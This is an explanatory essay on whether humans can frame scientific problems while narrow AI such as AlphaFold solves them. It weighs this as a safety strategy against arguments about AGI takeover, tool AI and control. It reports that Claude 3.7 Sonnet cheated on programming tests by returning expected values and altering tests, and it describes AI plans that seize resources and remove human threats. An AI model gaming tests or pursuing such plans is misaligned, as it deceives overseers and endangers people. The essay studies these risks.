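# Can humans keep framing scientific problems while AI solves them?

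## What does it mean to frame a scientific problem, and who says humans should keep doing it?

Problem framing, or problem formulation, means turning a vague aim or puzzle into a definite problem. A biologist who wants to do something about cancer has a definite problem once she has settled which protein to study, what to ask about it and what would count as an answer. Artificial intelligence (AI) now solves many scientific problems that people have stated precisely. This has prompted a proposal that people keep framing the problems while AI solves them, which is meant to secure the benefits of AI in science without its worst dangers.

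The proposal depends on distinguishing two kinds of problem. A problem is well-posed when someone has fixed its inputs, its permitted answers and its test of success before anyone starts solving it. (Mathematicians use the term more strictly, requiring that a solution exist, be unique and change only slightly when the data change slightly.) A problem is ill-structured when its goal, its test of success or the relevant facts are still partly open as work begins. The term "ill-structured" comes from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon.

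Most research starts with an ill-structured problem, and the unspecified parts are easy to miss. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells a case from the journal *Nature*. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates hypotheses, for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting the system's reading of the question, because it had treated certain clusters of proteins as the drug when they were the target. Overnight it produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one. Some weeks later Pertl ran the same request with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate added, and the system returned no viable hypothesis. Her budget had mattered from the start, but her first request left it out.

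### The six framing decisions

Framing consists of six choices:

1. **The aim:** what the work is for.
2. **The area:** which part of nature, and which line of attack, to look into.
3. **The specific question:** what exactly an answer would settle.
4. **The representation and measure of success:** how to write down the inputs and the answers, and how to score an answer.
5. **The split into parts:** which smaller problems to solve, and how their solutions fit together.
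6. **When to revise:** at what point to go back and change any of the other five.

The third choice is harder than it looks, because many grammatical questions aren't useful ones. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), Ross King, who built some of the first robot scientists, lists what a useful question needs. It should concern something still uncertain, be answerable in principle by observation, experiment or proof, connect to existing knowledge, have consequences for other beliefs or applications, be specific enough to guide an investigation, and be important enough to justify its cost.

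The sixth choice, reframing, means changing the question, the representation or the measure of success because of something learned while solving the problem, so framing can continue after solving begins. In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) present research as a straight line from question to test to keep their model simple, but they add that a scientist halfway through designing a solution may learn something that leads her to replace the question.

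Scientists often speak of research taste, meaning judgment about which problems are worth pursuing, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Taste overlaps with framing but also covers other decisions, such as how to interpret a result when the problem stays the same.

A handover happens when people give an AI system one or more framing decisions that people used to make. They can hand over one decision at a time, and some already do. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, these scientists often asked the system to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually brought the question or idea themselves and asked the system to refine or evaluate it. This group has therefore begun to hand over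 the choice of area but still mostly chooses the question. All the scientists were enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and the study's three authors all have ties to OpenAI. Asking whether humans still frame the problems is too coarse, because they may keep some of the six framing decisions and hand over others.

### One problem through all six: the shape of a protein

Protein structure prediction is the usual showpiece for AI in science. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids and folds into a three-dimensional shape. The input to the problem is the sequence of amino acids, which a biologist can write as a string of letters. The output is a position in space for the protein's atoms. A common score is the Global Distance Test. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the one that experimenters measured and computes

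GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of its measured place, P₂ the percentage within two ångströms, and so on. A perfect prediction scores 100; techyes (2020) shows one by AlphaFold, the system that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built for this problem, at 99.09.

People had settled nearly all of this before AlphaFold existed. Their aim was to understand disease and find drugs, and biologists wanted to know proteins' shapes because a protein's shape largely determines what it does. They had also chosen the area and the question. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis calls structure prediction a fifty-year-old grand challenge. The question was narrower than the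 popular name "protein folding" suggests. AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous, predicted a protein's static structure, but not how the chain folds into that shape or moves afterwards.

The measure of success comes mainly from a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which its organisers have held every two years since 1994 (毛 and 杨, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Xinhua). Its rules are based on the principle, summarised in the GoldLab Foundation's account of CASP, that a prediction method can be judged fairly only if the predictors work without knowing the answers. For the 2026 round, CASP (2026) looked for structures that experimenters were about to determine, released the sequences between May and August, and collected tens of thousands of models from over 100 research centres. Independent assessors then judged the models against the experimental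 results. A contest like this makes a problem fully well-posed because the organisers fix the input, the form of the answer and the test before any competitor starts, and no competitor can change the test afterwards.

The organisers also split much of the problem into parts. The 2026 contest had separate tasks for single protein chains, for complexes of several chains, for antibodies bound to their targets, and for estimating how accurate a given model is. DeepMind's researchers made further choices of this kind when they designed the network, chose its training data and defined the error it was trained to reduce.

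DeepMind's decision to take the problem on was also a framing decision. According to Hassabis, a problem suits present AI methods if researchers can describe it as a search through an enormous space of combinations, have enough data (or a good enough simulator) to learn the layout of that space, and have a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. The company then looks for "root node" problems, whose solution opens new branches of research.

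AlphaFold's part was to search for the protein's shape. An average protein has roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, too many to try one by one in the lifetime of the universe. The network learned which shapes are plausible for which sequences from about 150,000 structures that structural biologists had worked out over three or four decades. It could then propose a structure for an unfamiliar protein within seconds. AlphaFold therefore did a very large share of the labour but little of the framing. King says that for predictive models in general, people define the problem, decide how to represent inputs and outputs, select the data and specify the measure of success.

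People also decided to revise the problem. According to CASP, programs first got the overall fold of most proteins right in 2018, and in 2020, the year of AlphaFold 2, many computed structures rivalled experimental ones. DeepMind's researchers then changed the question. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins interact in pairs with other proteins, DNA, RNA and smaller molecules, and Hassabis would like to model pathways next and eventually simulate a whole cell. AlphaFold 2 could not have proposed that change, because it only output structures.

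Google has shut down the AlphaFold project and moved most of the team's key members to other work, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*. The problem AlphaFold worked on, predicting protein structures, is only partly solved. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the 2024 prediction contest, judges the folds of single domains (the compact units that make up larger proteins) nearly solved, while *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* counts complexes as still unsolved, especially those of antibodies with their targets.

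### The division-of-labour view

On the division-of-labour view, humans should frame scientific problems and AI should solve the well-posed problems that result. In its full form, the view also distinguishes narrow AI from general world-modelling cognition. Narrow AI, such as AlphaFold, is built and trained for one kind of task and has little competence outside it. General world-modelling cognition is the ability to build and use models of how any part of the world works, including parts the system never trained on. AlphaFold models the shapes proteins take, but it has no model of laboratories, budgets, diseases or people, and it never needed one to predict structures.

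Defenders of the view have a strong case. Aims depend on what people want, and skill at solving problems can't determine whether a cure for malaria should come before a better battery. Once people have stated a problem precisely, a machine can search through more possible solutions than any person could, and people can check its answer against a test they chose in advance. The search requires little general knowledge. King argues this about science as a whole, saying that a system working on a particular scientific problem mainly needs the direct scientific context and can do without "comprehensive knowledge of vegetables, politics and every other aspect of the world". If that is right, society could get new medicines and materials from solvers too limited to pursue aims of their own, which is the safety argument for dividing the work this way. AlphaFold shows that this arrangement has worked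 for at least one famous problem.

Several prominent scientists hold some version of the view that humans should keep asking the questions. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told a conference in October 2026 that AI has the answers and humans need to supply the questions, and that a good question now matters more than the ability to carry out the work. *在第二届国际人工智能科学家大会上，专家表示* (吴, 2026) reports the speech in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Levitt expects every scientist to lead a team of AI agents, and the best scientists to be those who ask the best questions. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads research at Google DeepMind, describes AI in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) as science's newest instrument, which scientists use on the bottlenecks they most want to clear.

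Hassabis is cited most often, but his claim is more limited than the citations suggest. "Asking the right question is the hardest part of science," he says in an interview, adding that AI systems do not yet have the creativity it takes. For "the next decade or so" he expects human experts to supply the conjectures and hypotheses, with AI as a tool that makes them perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. After that, he thinks, the systems may become more like collaborators. His forecast of a human role is limited to that period and rests on what present systems lack. He does not argue that people ought to keep framing the questions once machines can do it well, and his company is trying to build machines that can.

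Among economists, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto has the most developed version. A second-hand report, 张 (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, has him saying that the most valuable part of research is now asking questions. His chapter with McHale and Oettl gives the reasoning. They divide research into four stages: generating a question, generating an idea that might answer it, designing a specific candidate solution, and testing it. The productivity of science is the product of the productivities of the four stages,

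ω = α × β × γ × δ,

with α for questions, β for ideas, γ for designs and δ for tests. They place AlphaFold in the third stage, where the search spaces are too complex for human minds and data are plentiful. Judgment, which they define as the ability to discern and evaluate the practical and normative significance of actual and possible states of the world, remains the human contribution. It matters most where data are sparse.

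Even so, Agrawal and colleagues do not reserve the first stage for people. They discuss algorithms that already help researchers find questions, for example by searching for data that contradict an established theory. They accept that AI may eventually reach human-level judgment, and assume only that this will stay hard for about ten years. King would leave even less to humans in the long run. He grants that people are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones, but he wants AI scientists that formulate problems themselves. He would mainly keep the first of the six decisions, the aim, under human authority.

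So none of them defends the whole view. They agree that humans are better at framing problems at present, and several expect that to last about a decade. Hardly any of them asks for a narrow solver, and Levitt's agents write code, teach him new fields and summarise text. A well-posed problem doesn't guarantee a narrow solver either. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) had general-purpose coding agents predict protein structures, which is AlphaFold's task. According to a machine-written summary of the results, the agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it.

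The division's prospects therefore depend partly on whether the general thinking in science happens mainly in framing problems. Hassabis seems to believe something close to this, since one of his tests for artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, is whether a machine that knows only the physics of 1910 could arrive at general relativity. If he is right, people who keep the framing can leave the solving to narrow systems. But if solving hard problems also requires general world-modelling, the division loses much of its safety benefit, even if people keep careful control of the framing.

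The second is whether the division would last. In Agrawal's formula, doubling α raises scientific output exactly as much as doubling γ. If AI became good at generating questions, laboratories would therefore have the same reason to use it for that as they had to use AlphaFold to predict protein structures.

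## Why would leaving framing to humans make AI safer?

People propose this division of labour because they worry about losing control of AI. A system that can do science as well as people can might also be able to get its way against people, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system aims at what people want (the alignment problem). If the worry is right, a laboratory that builds an artificial scientist to cure cancer will have built something dangerous, whether or not it finds the cure. Defenders of the division hope to find the cure with AI that solves problems but leaves the framing to humans.

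### From doing science to being dangerous

Rob Bensinger linked scientific ability to danger in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Bensinger defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, though evolution didn't select for either. He uses "STEM-level AGI" for an AI with enough of this basic ability to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do.

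Bensinger contrasts this equipment with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which only ever considers sequences of board positions. He says the physical world is too complex to simulate in full, so anyone reasoning about it has to choose a level of detail, then choose which features at that level to think about, and spend most of their effort on the tiny subset of questions that bear on the problem. Scientific problems vary so much that the rules of thumb for making these choices must be general. Choosing representations and smaller questions looks a lot like framing, but Bensinger treats it as something the reasoner itself does the whole time it is solving a problem.

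He thinks AI developers will find general reasoners, as evolution did, before they find a narrow system that matches smart humans across all the work of one hard science. He suspects such a narrow system is possible in principle. He also expects general reasoners to overtake human scientists as soon as they are built, or very soon afterwards. People can barely multiply modest numbers in their heads, while engineers can design software for mathematics and run it on more computers.

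Bensinger defines a plan as a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards some state that is hard to reach. He imagines drawing one at random from all the plans that could be written down, weighted by length, knowing only that it would succeed at something superhumanly ambitious, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Carrying out that plan, he argues, would very probably kill everyone. Success at such a task usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. The plan is also likelier to succeed if it includes gathering resources and eliminating threats, and humans both use resources and pose a threat. He concludes that the danger comes from the task and the thinking it requires, and doesn't depend on the machine being self-aware or on anything mysterious about "agents".

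Bensinger's companion piece, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, adds that a system which has to be strategic about its own thoughts will be hard to stop from being strategic about the outside world. It also argues that keeping people in the loop does not remove the danger, because someone who carries messages between the parts of a system, or does physical work for it, may not understand what the steps accomplish together. A scientist who poses one sub-problem after another on a machine's advice could be in the same position.

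The argument is weakest where it moves from random plans to the plans a real system would produce. Nobody has measured the space of possible plans, and engineers who train a system on human writing and correct its mistakes are not drawing from that space at random. Bensinger acknowledges in a footnote that neither random plans nor the plans of human geniuses are a good approximation of what current methods produce. He thinks random plans are closer in the ways that matter, because AI systems lack the psychology all humans share and won't stay weak.

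Critics reject other steps of the argument. If Ross King is right that a scientific system needs little beyond its direct scientific context, the link between science and general reasoning disappears. Kraus disputes the sudden jump in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which makes much the same case as Bensinger. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems too powerful to recall. He adds that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that AI developers, unlike evolution, can pause, run tests and make changes. He also thinks it is hard to rule out that near-future systems will be reliably safe and still produce useful insights. In that case, useful scientific AI would arrive well before dangerous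 AI, and society would have less need for a strict division of labour. But Kraus considers these questions unsettled, and grants that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### The reply, in four premises

Bensinger's argument is about plans, and a predicted protein structure isn't a plan. It is a list of coordinates, and biologists decide what to do with it. Defenders of the division of labour can therefore accept most of what Bensinger says about artificial scientists and still deny that anyone needs to build one. Their reply has four premises:

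1. People can separate framing a scientific problem from solving it.
2. The general, dangerous thinking happens in the framing.
3. Narrow solvers are enough to get the results people want.
4. People will go on doing the framing.

If people can't separate framing from solving, they have no self-contained job to give the solver. When a chemist's program runs into an unexpected side reaction, it would have to either wait for her to change the target or change the target on its own. If this happened often enough, either she would do most of the work or the program would do much of the framing. To keep the two separate, people must be able to split a hard problem into well-posed parts and give them to a narrow system.

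The safety case rests mainly on the claim that the dangerous thinking happens in framing. If that claim is false, people could keep all six decisions and still build the kind of system Bensinger fears. His account of a reasoner that constantly chooses what to think about directly challenges the claim. Judging it requires knowing whether framing a problem takes more general thinking than solving one.

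If narrow solvers aren't enough, the arrangement stays safe but becomes disappointing, at least at first. Laboratories would then have to choose between giving up some cures and building more general solvers. A commenter on *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that safe narrow AI could deliver almost everything specific that people hope to get from AGI, from regenerative medicine to better geoengineering. The commenter's evidence includes search engines and statistics packages used in the behavioural sciences. Those tools help researchers but leave them to do most of the solving as well as the framing, so they don't show that a narrow system could do the solving. Whether narrow solvers are enough also depends on how far people can split hard problems into parts.

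Finally, the protection lasts only as long as people keep framing the problems. Whether they will depends on how well AI systems can choose and formulate research questions, who frames the problems in AI-assisted research today, and whether competition pushes laboratories to hand the framing over. People might also end up only approving questions that a machine wrote, which may not count as framing.

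Even if all four premises are true, the division protects people only from a machine that escapes their control. It doesn't stop a person from deliberately framing a harmful problem, such as how to make a virus spread faster, and giving it to an obedient solver.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early proposal of this kind in 2012, when he criticised MIRI (then the Singularity Institute) for assuming that advanced AI would have to be an agent. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

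His model is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and then leaves the driver to follow it or ask for another. Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as sharing a first step:

- **Both:** calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a set of data D.
- **Agent:** carry out A.
- **Tool:** show the user A, its likely effects and the alternatives.

Programmers can leave out the execution if they can separate it from the calculation. When a tool would do better with more data, it can show the user which data would help and why, without collecting them itself. Karnofsky sees no reason to expect such a program to deceive anyone, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximize P in the world.

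Tool AI need not be narrow. Karnofsky described a "tool-AGI" that could know about anything but would only give advice. The user still chooses the aim, the area and the question, and she can change the parameters if she dislikes an answer. She has less control over the measure of success. In a program Karnofsky sketched during an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, the machine builds its own scoring function from the user's request. It would therefore determine what counts as a good answer, unless the user had already specified that precisely.

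Much of Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) concerns what this sketch leaves unexplained. The program must understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict the effects of actions, find good plans without examining every possible one, and explain the result. An agent would need nearly all of these abilities too. Yudkowsky illustrates the planning problem with the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about thirty years, new mathematics and new programs to show that twenty moves always suffice to solve it. A planner that improved on such results would have to do original computer science, and it would still have all of that ability if it never carried out its plans.

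He also argues that advice changes the world through the people who read it. In an example he borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and in despair he takes his own life. The system has succeeded by its own measure, because the disease is gone and the cure cost nothing. The patient kept control of the aim and the question, but he stated the measure of success badly, and the system was powerful enough to exploit the mistake.

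Yudkowsky's other example is a system that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer. He writes that people couldn't verify that the protein would fold as the system predicted. This worry is less convincing now, since CASP's assessors already check predicted structures against measured ones. The division of labour has an advantage over tool AI in general, because people may be able to test the answer to a well-posed problem without trusting the machine. But a test of the protein's shape can't establish that the protein cures cancer. Someone still has to frame and run further tests, ending with trials in patients.

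Yudkowsky allows that tool AI, a planner that only gives advice, might be the best design. He mainly denies that it is obviously best or that it makes alignment research unnecessary. He also doubts that software naturally stops at giving advice, since cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders without human approval. The writer Gwern Branwen later made an economic argument that tools tend to become agents.

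### Three later designs

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that highly capable AI need not be a single mind. He described "comprehensive AI services", many separate systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents while another designs circuits and a third checks the designs for faults. Some services help developers build new ones, so together they could eventually cover any task people want done, and no one system would need to pursue a long-term goal of its own. People would still choose the aims and decide what to ask for, but they could leave much of the work of splitting a large job into parts to services that plan and coordinate the work of others.

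*Ten years ago, everyone was talking about superintelligence* (2019), a review of Drexler's report, points out that it is easy to tell a machine to maximise clicks or profits, because both are objective criteria, but much harder to tell it to give users real value or to make a company behave responsibly. The report doesn't specifically discuss this difficulty. AI may therefore strengthen some of society's worst tendencies more than its better ones, even when every service does exactly what people ask. Keeping the choice of measure in human hands doesn't solve this if people choose whatever is easiest to score. Bensinger would raise a different objection. He thinks that having all the sciences at once is much more powerful than the sum of their separate effects, because an insight in one field can lead to dozens in others. A collection of services that exploited those connections might have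 the abilities he worries about, even if no single service had them.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed another restriction with colleagues in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would answer questions by working out what those theories imply. Both would represent uncertainty explicitly, so the system could give a probability when several theories fit the data. Bengio's group also wants to use it as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from another AI's proposed actions and blocks those that are too risky. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the approach.

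People would still choose the aims and ask the questions of a Scientist AI, but the system would produce the theories and many of the representations. It would also be general, since its purpose is to model the whole world. Unlike supporters of the division-of-labour view, Bengio thinks the danger comes from systems that have goals and act on them, so he sees no need to keep general thinking away from machines. If Bensinger is right that the danger comes from the thinking itself, removing goals and actions may not be enough, because a good explainer also has to direct its thinking towards useful questions.

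In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that society should not build AI systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. A system with only one or two of these properties could still be very useful. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures far better than people can but is neither general nor autonomous. To keep developers from combining all three properties, Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power they use to train and run models, and stricter liability for systems that come close to having all three.

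Aguirre's design fits the division of labour best of the four. On the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, he says that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because the world already has human ones, and that doctors and chemists would make enormous gains with powerful tools. Scientists could then keep all six framing decisions, though his rule doesn't require them to, since a general system with little autonomy could still suggest questions. He also accepts that cures would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". Narrow solvers are therefore more likely to be enough, because he doesn't expect them to deliver everything an artificial scientist could, or as fast.

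### Why not build only narrow AI for science?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could keep a highly capable system in the role of a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks. It returned the exact values that the tests expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes it altered the tests. Another page, *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, argues that passivity conflicts with usefulness. It notes that many people who seem lazy start grabbing resources when they play a board game.

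The cheating is especially a problem for the division of labour, because a solver may pass the fixed test without solving the problem. CASP's organisers guard against this by using proteins whose structures no competitor has seen. A laboratory can do the same only if it has a test that the solver can't read or change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a general-purpose model, however, so its behaviour is weak evidence about a system like AlphaFold, which has no access to the measurements used to judge its predictions.

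MIRI addresses narrow AI for science more directly in MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, which presents the views of Yudkowsky and Soares. They don't think it strictly impossible to get important medical research from a system too weak and narrow to be dangerous. They sketch how a very careful project might try:

1. A weak AI reads medical papers and extracts only the medical facts, which it writes in a special-purpose language.
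2. Researchers train a new AI on those facts alone, so that it learns nothing directly about human psychology, about reprogramming itself or about the wider world.
3. They make this second system more capable by degrees and stop at the first warning sign.

Ordinary papers are unsuitable as training material because they mention the wider world and reveal much about the people who wrote them. By excluding them, the note suggests, researchers might get cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before any warning sign appeared. People would make every framing decision outside the system, including the decision to stop.

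But the note also argues that this approach has a limit, because medical facts are "shadows cast by a larger world", and a system that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually begin to infer what that world is like. Every new ability adds some danger, but some add much more than others. Programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory would make a system dangerous sooner than medicine would. Ranking abilities by danger is not the same as separating framing from solving, since a well-posed programming problem might call for riskier abilities than an open-ended question about the liver.

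Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer that nobody tried the project. They don't expect it to work in practice, and they would trust no more than about ten people to run it. They complain that when a warning sign appears, researchers at existing laboratories try one patch after another until the sign goes away, which selects for systems that hide their faults. They don't think governments should take their word that the project would be safe, even with their favourite researchers in charge.

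The note assumes that a useful medical AI would need reasonably general abilities to predict and steer events, but AlphaFold needed much narrower ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's case against narrow AI for science is therefore strongest where progress requires a system to reason about medicine as a whole, and weakest where scientists can isolate a problem as cleanly as they did protein structure.

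## Does framing a problem take more general thinking than solving one?

If people keep framing problems for safety's sake, framing needs to be the part of research that takes general thinking. Battleday and Gershman, of Harvard's psychology department, argue in detail that it is. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) divides research into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". An easy problem, such as AlphaFold's, is well posed. A scientist specifies a function to optimise, collects examples and applies an optimisation tool. Battleday and Gershman call such problems easy because of their form, and accept that solving one can take a great deal of engineering.

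Battleday and Gershman argue that the hard problem in science is coming up with the problem to solve. Einstein, they write, didn't have a better function approximator in his head than his peers did, and great scientists are more often "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems". They see the same difficulty outside scientific revolutions, such as when a first-year graduate student looks for something to work on and has no ready list of optimisation problems to choose from.

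They say scientists break the hard problem into two tasks. Domain specification means deciding which phenomena a theory should explain. Constraint specification means deciding what the theory must respect, given what people already know inside and outside the field. Together they cover most of the six framing decisions, since the domain settles the area and much of the question, and the constraints settle the representation and the measure of success. After that, looking for a theory is an easy problem. But scientists usually have to specify the problem more than once, because a theory may turn out to contradict itself or to explain more than expected.

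### Oxygen with hindsight and without

Battleday and Gershman's best example is the discovery of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists knew that lead gets heavier when heated slowly in air. Their theory implied that it should get lighter, because it held that a heated metal gives off phlogiston, a kind of flammable earth, and leaves behind a powder called a calx. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated the calx of mercury and collected a gas in which things burned unusually well. Antoine Lavoisier later named the gas oxygen and concluded that it enters a metal during heating, which explains the extra weight.

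In 1986 Donald Rose and Pat Langley published STAHLp, a program meant to reproduce this discovery. STAHLp handles statements of only two kinds: which substances are present before and after a reaction, and what a substance consists of. Rose and Langley gave it two beliefs:

1. Mercury consists of calx of mercury and phlogiston. (This was the theory of Georg Ernst Stahl, after whom they named the program.)
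2. Calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas. (This was Priestley's observation.)

With M for mercury, C for its calx, P for phlogiston and O for the gas, the beliefs are

M = C + P

C = M + O.

Substituting the first belief into the second gives C = C + P + O. The calx cancels, so phlogiston and oxygen together equal nothing. STAHLp has rules for spotting such a contradiction and tracing it back to the beliefs that caused it. It then lists possible corrections and picks the one that changes the fewest other statements. Here it adds oxygen to the left of the first belief, making it M + O = C + P. Substituting again gives C = C + P, so the two beliefs agree completely only if phlogiston is removed too. That leaves M + O = C, which is Lavoisier's account that mercury and oxygen combine to form the calx.

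The deduction takes a few lines, but Lavoisier had to do several other things before anyone could have written them. Most chemists in continental Europe didn't think air had chemical properties or combined with other substances. They explained substances as mixtures of earth, water and sometimes fire, so they couldn't count a gas as an ingredient. Lavoisier expanded chemistry to include air, and then every operation that absorbs or releases it.

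Lavoisier also had to establish that weight is conserved in a reaction, because the cancellation depends on it. Chemists weighed solids and liquids before and after a reaction but didn't routinely measure the surrounding air, so their sums seldom balanced. Many believed that a substance, even a diamond, could dissipate into nothing, and to them "phlogiston and oxygen equal nothing" wasn't obviously a contradiction. Lavoisier required the total weight before and after to be equal, and used the density of air to convert changes in its volume into changes in weight. When the results disagreed, he concluded that there were several airs with different densities, and developed new equipment to measure them. He found that ordinary air is a mixture, and that heating the calx of mercury with charcoal releases a different air from heating it alone. By the end he had changed what chemists meant by an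 element, so that the term covered substances such as carbon and no longer covered earth, water, air and fire.

Rose and Langley also chose which facts to leave out. Chemists had reported that pouring nitrous acid on mercury produces coloured fumes. The evidence that metals other than lead gain weight was often inconclusive or even negative. Battleday and Gershman suspect that STAHLp might have reached other conclusions if it had started from the records Lavoisier actually faced.

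The history is good evidence that framing needs wider knowledge than the deduction that follows, but it doesn't settle how much wider. Lavoisier went beyond the chemistry of his day to gases, instruments and the physics of weight, but he didn't need a theory of politics or of other people's minds. Ross King's view that a scientific system needs little beyond its direct scientific context could be consistent with this example, if that context can grow as the work goes on.

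### Physics in the column headings

AI Feynman, a program by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, finds formulas in tables of measurements. One of its test tables has a column for a force, F, and nine more for the quantities that might determine it: two masses, the three coordinates of each object, and Newton's gravitational constant, G. The formula to recover is Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²].

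The program first uses units to combine the variables into a smaller set without units. A neural network then detects that only the differences between the coordinates matter, since moving both objects together leaves the force unchanged. The program splits the unknown formula into factors and fits polynomials to them. It stops when the squared error is small enough.

This is impressive work, but the table already contains most of the physics. Newton had to suppose that a gravitational constant existed, that only mass and position mattered, and that bodies act on each other at a distance instead of through a medium. Those assumptions supply the column headings. The program's methods also rely on features that physicists noticed in laws they already had, such as symmetry and low powers. Even the choice of rows helps, because no measurement comes from near a mass so large that Newton's law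 would visibly fail. Battleday and Gershman contrast this with the work of James Clerk Maxwell, who repeatedly revised both his model and its scope while developing his theory of the electromagnetic field.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter criticised programs like STAHLp in 1992. As Battleday and Gershman summarise the criticism, these programs succeed because their makers represent the problem in hindsight, including only relevant data and organising them so that the program's rules of thumb easily extract the answer. The programs therefore leave out the central difficulty of where a theory's basic terms come from and how anyone knows they are the right ones.

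### The case that framing is just more search

Herbert Simon, who coined the term "ill-structured", disagreed. He and Langley held that scientific thinking is ordinary problem solving applied to different and sometimes harder problems. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) traces the idea of AI for science to their work on inferring equations from data.

Langley's program BACON shows why they were optimistic. It compares two columns of numbers. If one rises while the other rises, it computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. It adds the result as a new column and repeats the process until some column is constant. The method works on the distances of planets from the Sun (D, with the Earth's distance as 1) and the time they take to go round it (P, in years):

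| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program tries D/P. That falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D by D/P and gets D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant. This is Kepler's third law of planetary motion, and the program finds it without any information about what a planet is.

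The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi argued with Simon in print about what such programs prove. In *The Systems Model of Creativity*, Csikszentmihalyi (2014) recounts that Simon told the American Psychological Association that his program could make in minutes discoveries that had taken the original scientists years. Simon concluded that creativity was nothing more than fast problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that the original scientists had to decide which information mattered, while Simon's software was given both the information and the method.

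Simon's side can answer that choosing the columns is also a search. If BACON started with twenty facts about each planet, including its colour and brightness, it would have 190 pairs to try instead of one, which would take longer but require nothing new. A programmer could likewise make Lavoisier's decision to count air as a chemical substance one move in a search through the kinds of things an equation may contain. STAHLp already revises its starting assumptions when they lead to contradictions. If this is right, framing a problem is search in a larger space and needs no special faculty.

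Battleday and Gershman object that a search for patterns can't start until something determines which patterns are interesting, important or useful. Taste and the standards of a community help determine this. But they also say that a good graduate adviser teaches students which problems matter and which explanations count. If students can learn this from an adviser, it seems to be more knowledge that guides the search, which is roughly what Simon would expect.

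Simon's view that framing a problem uses no special faculty is compatible with Battleday and Gershman's view that it takes broader knowledge than solving one.

Trying 190 pairs is easy, but the list of things that might bear on an open question has no obvious end, and a scientist can narrow it only by knowing a lot about what is likely to matter. If framing differs from solving only in the size of the search, it is hard to divide the two between humans and AI, because no natural barrier separates them and a developer who keeps widening a solver's search will gradually turn it into a framer.

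### Art students and their still lifes

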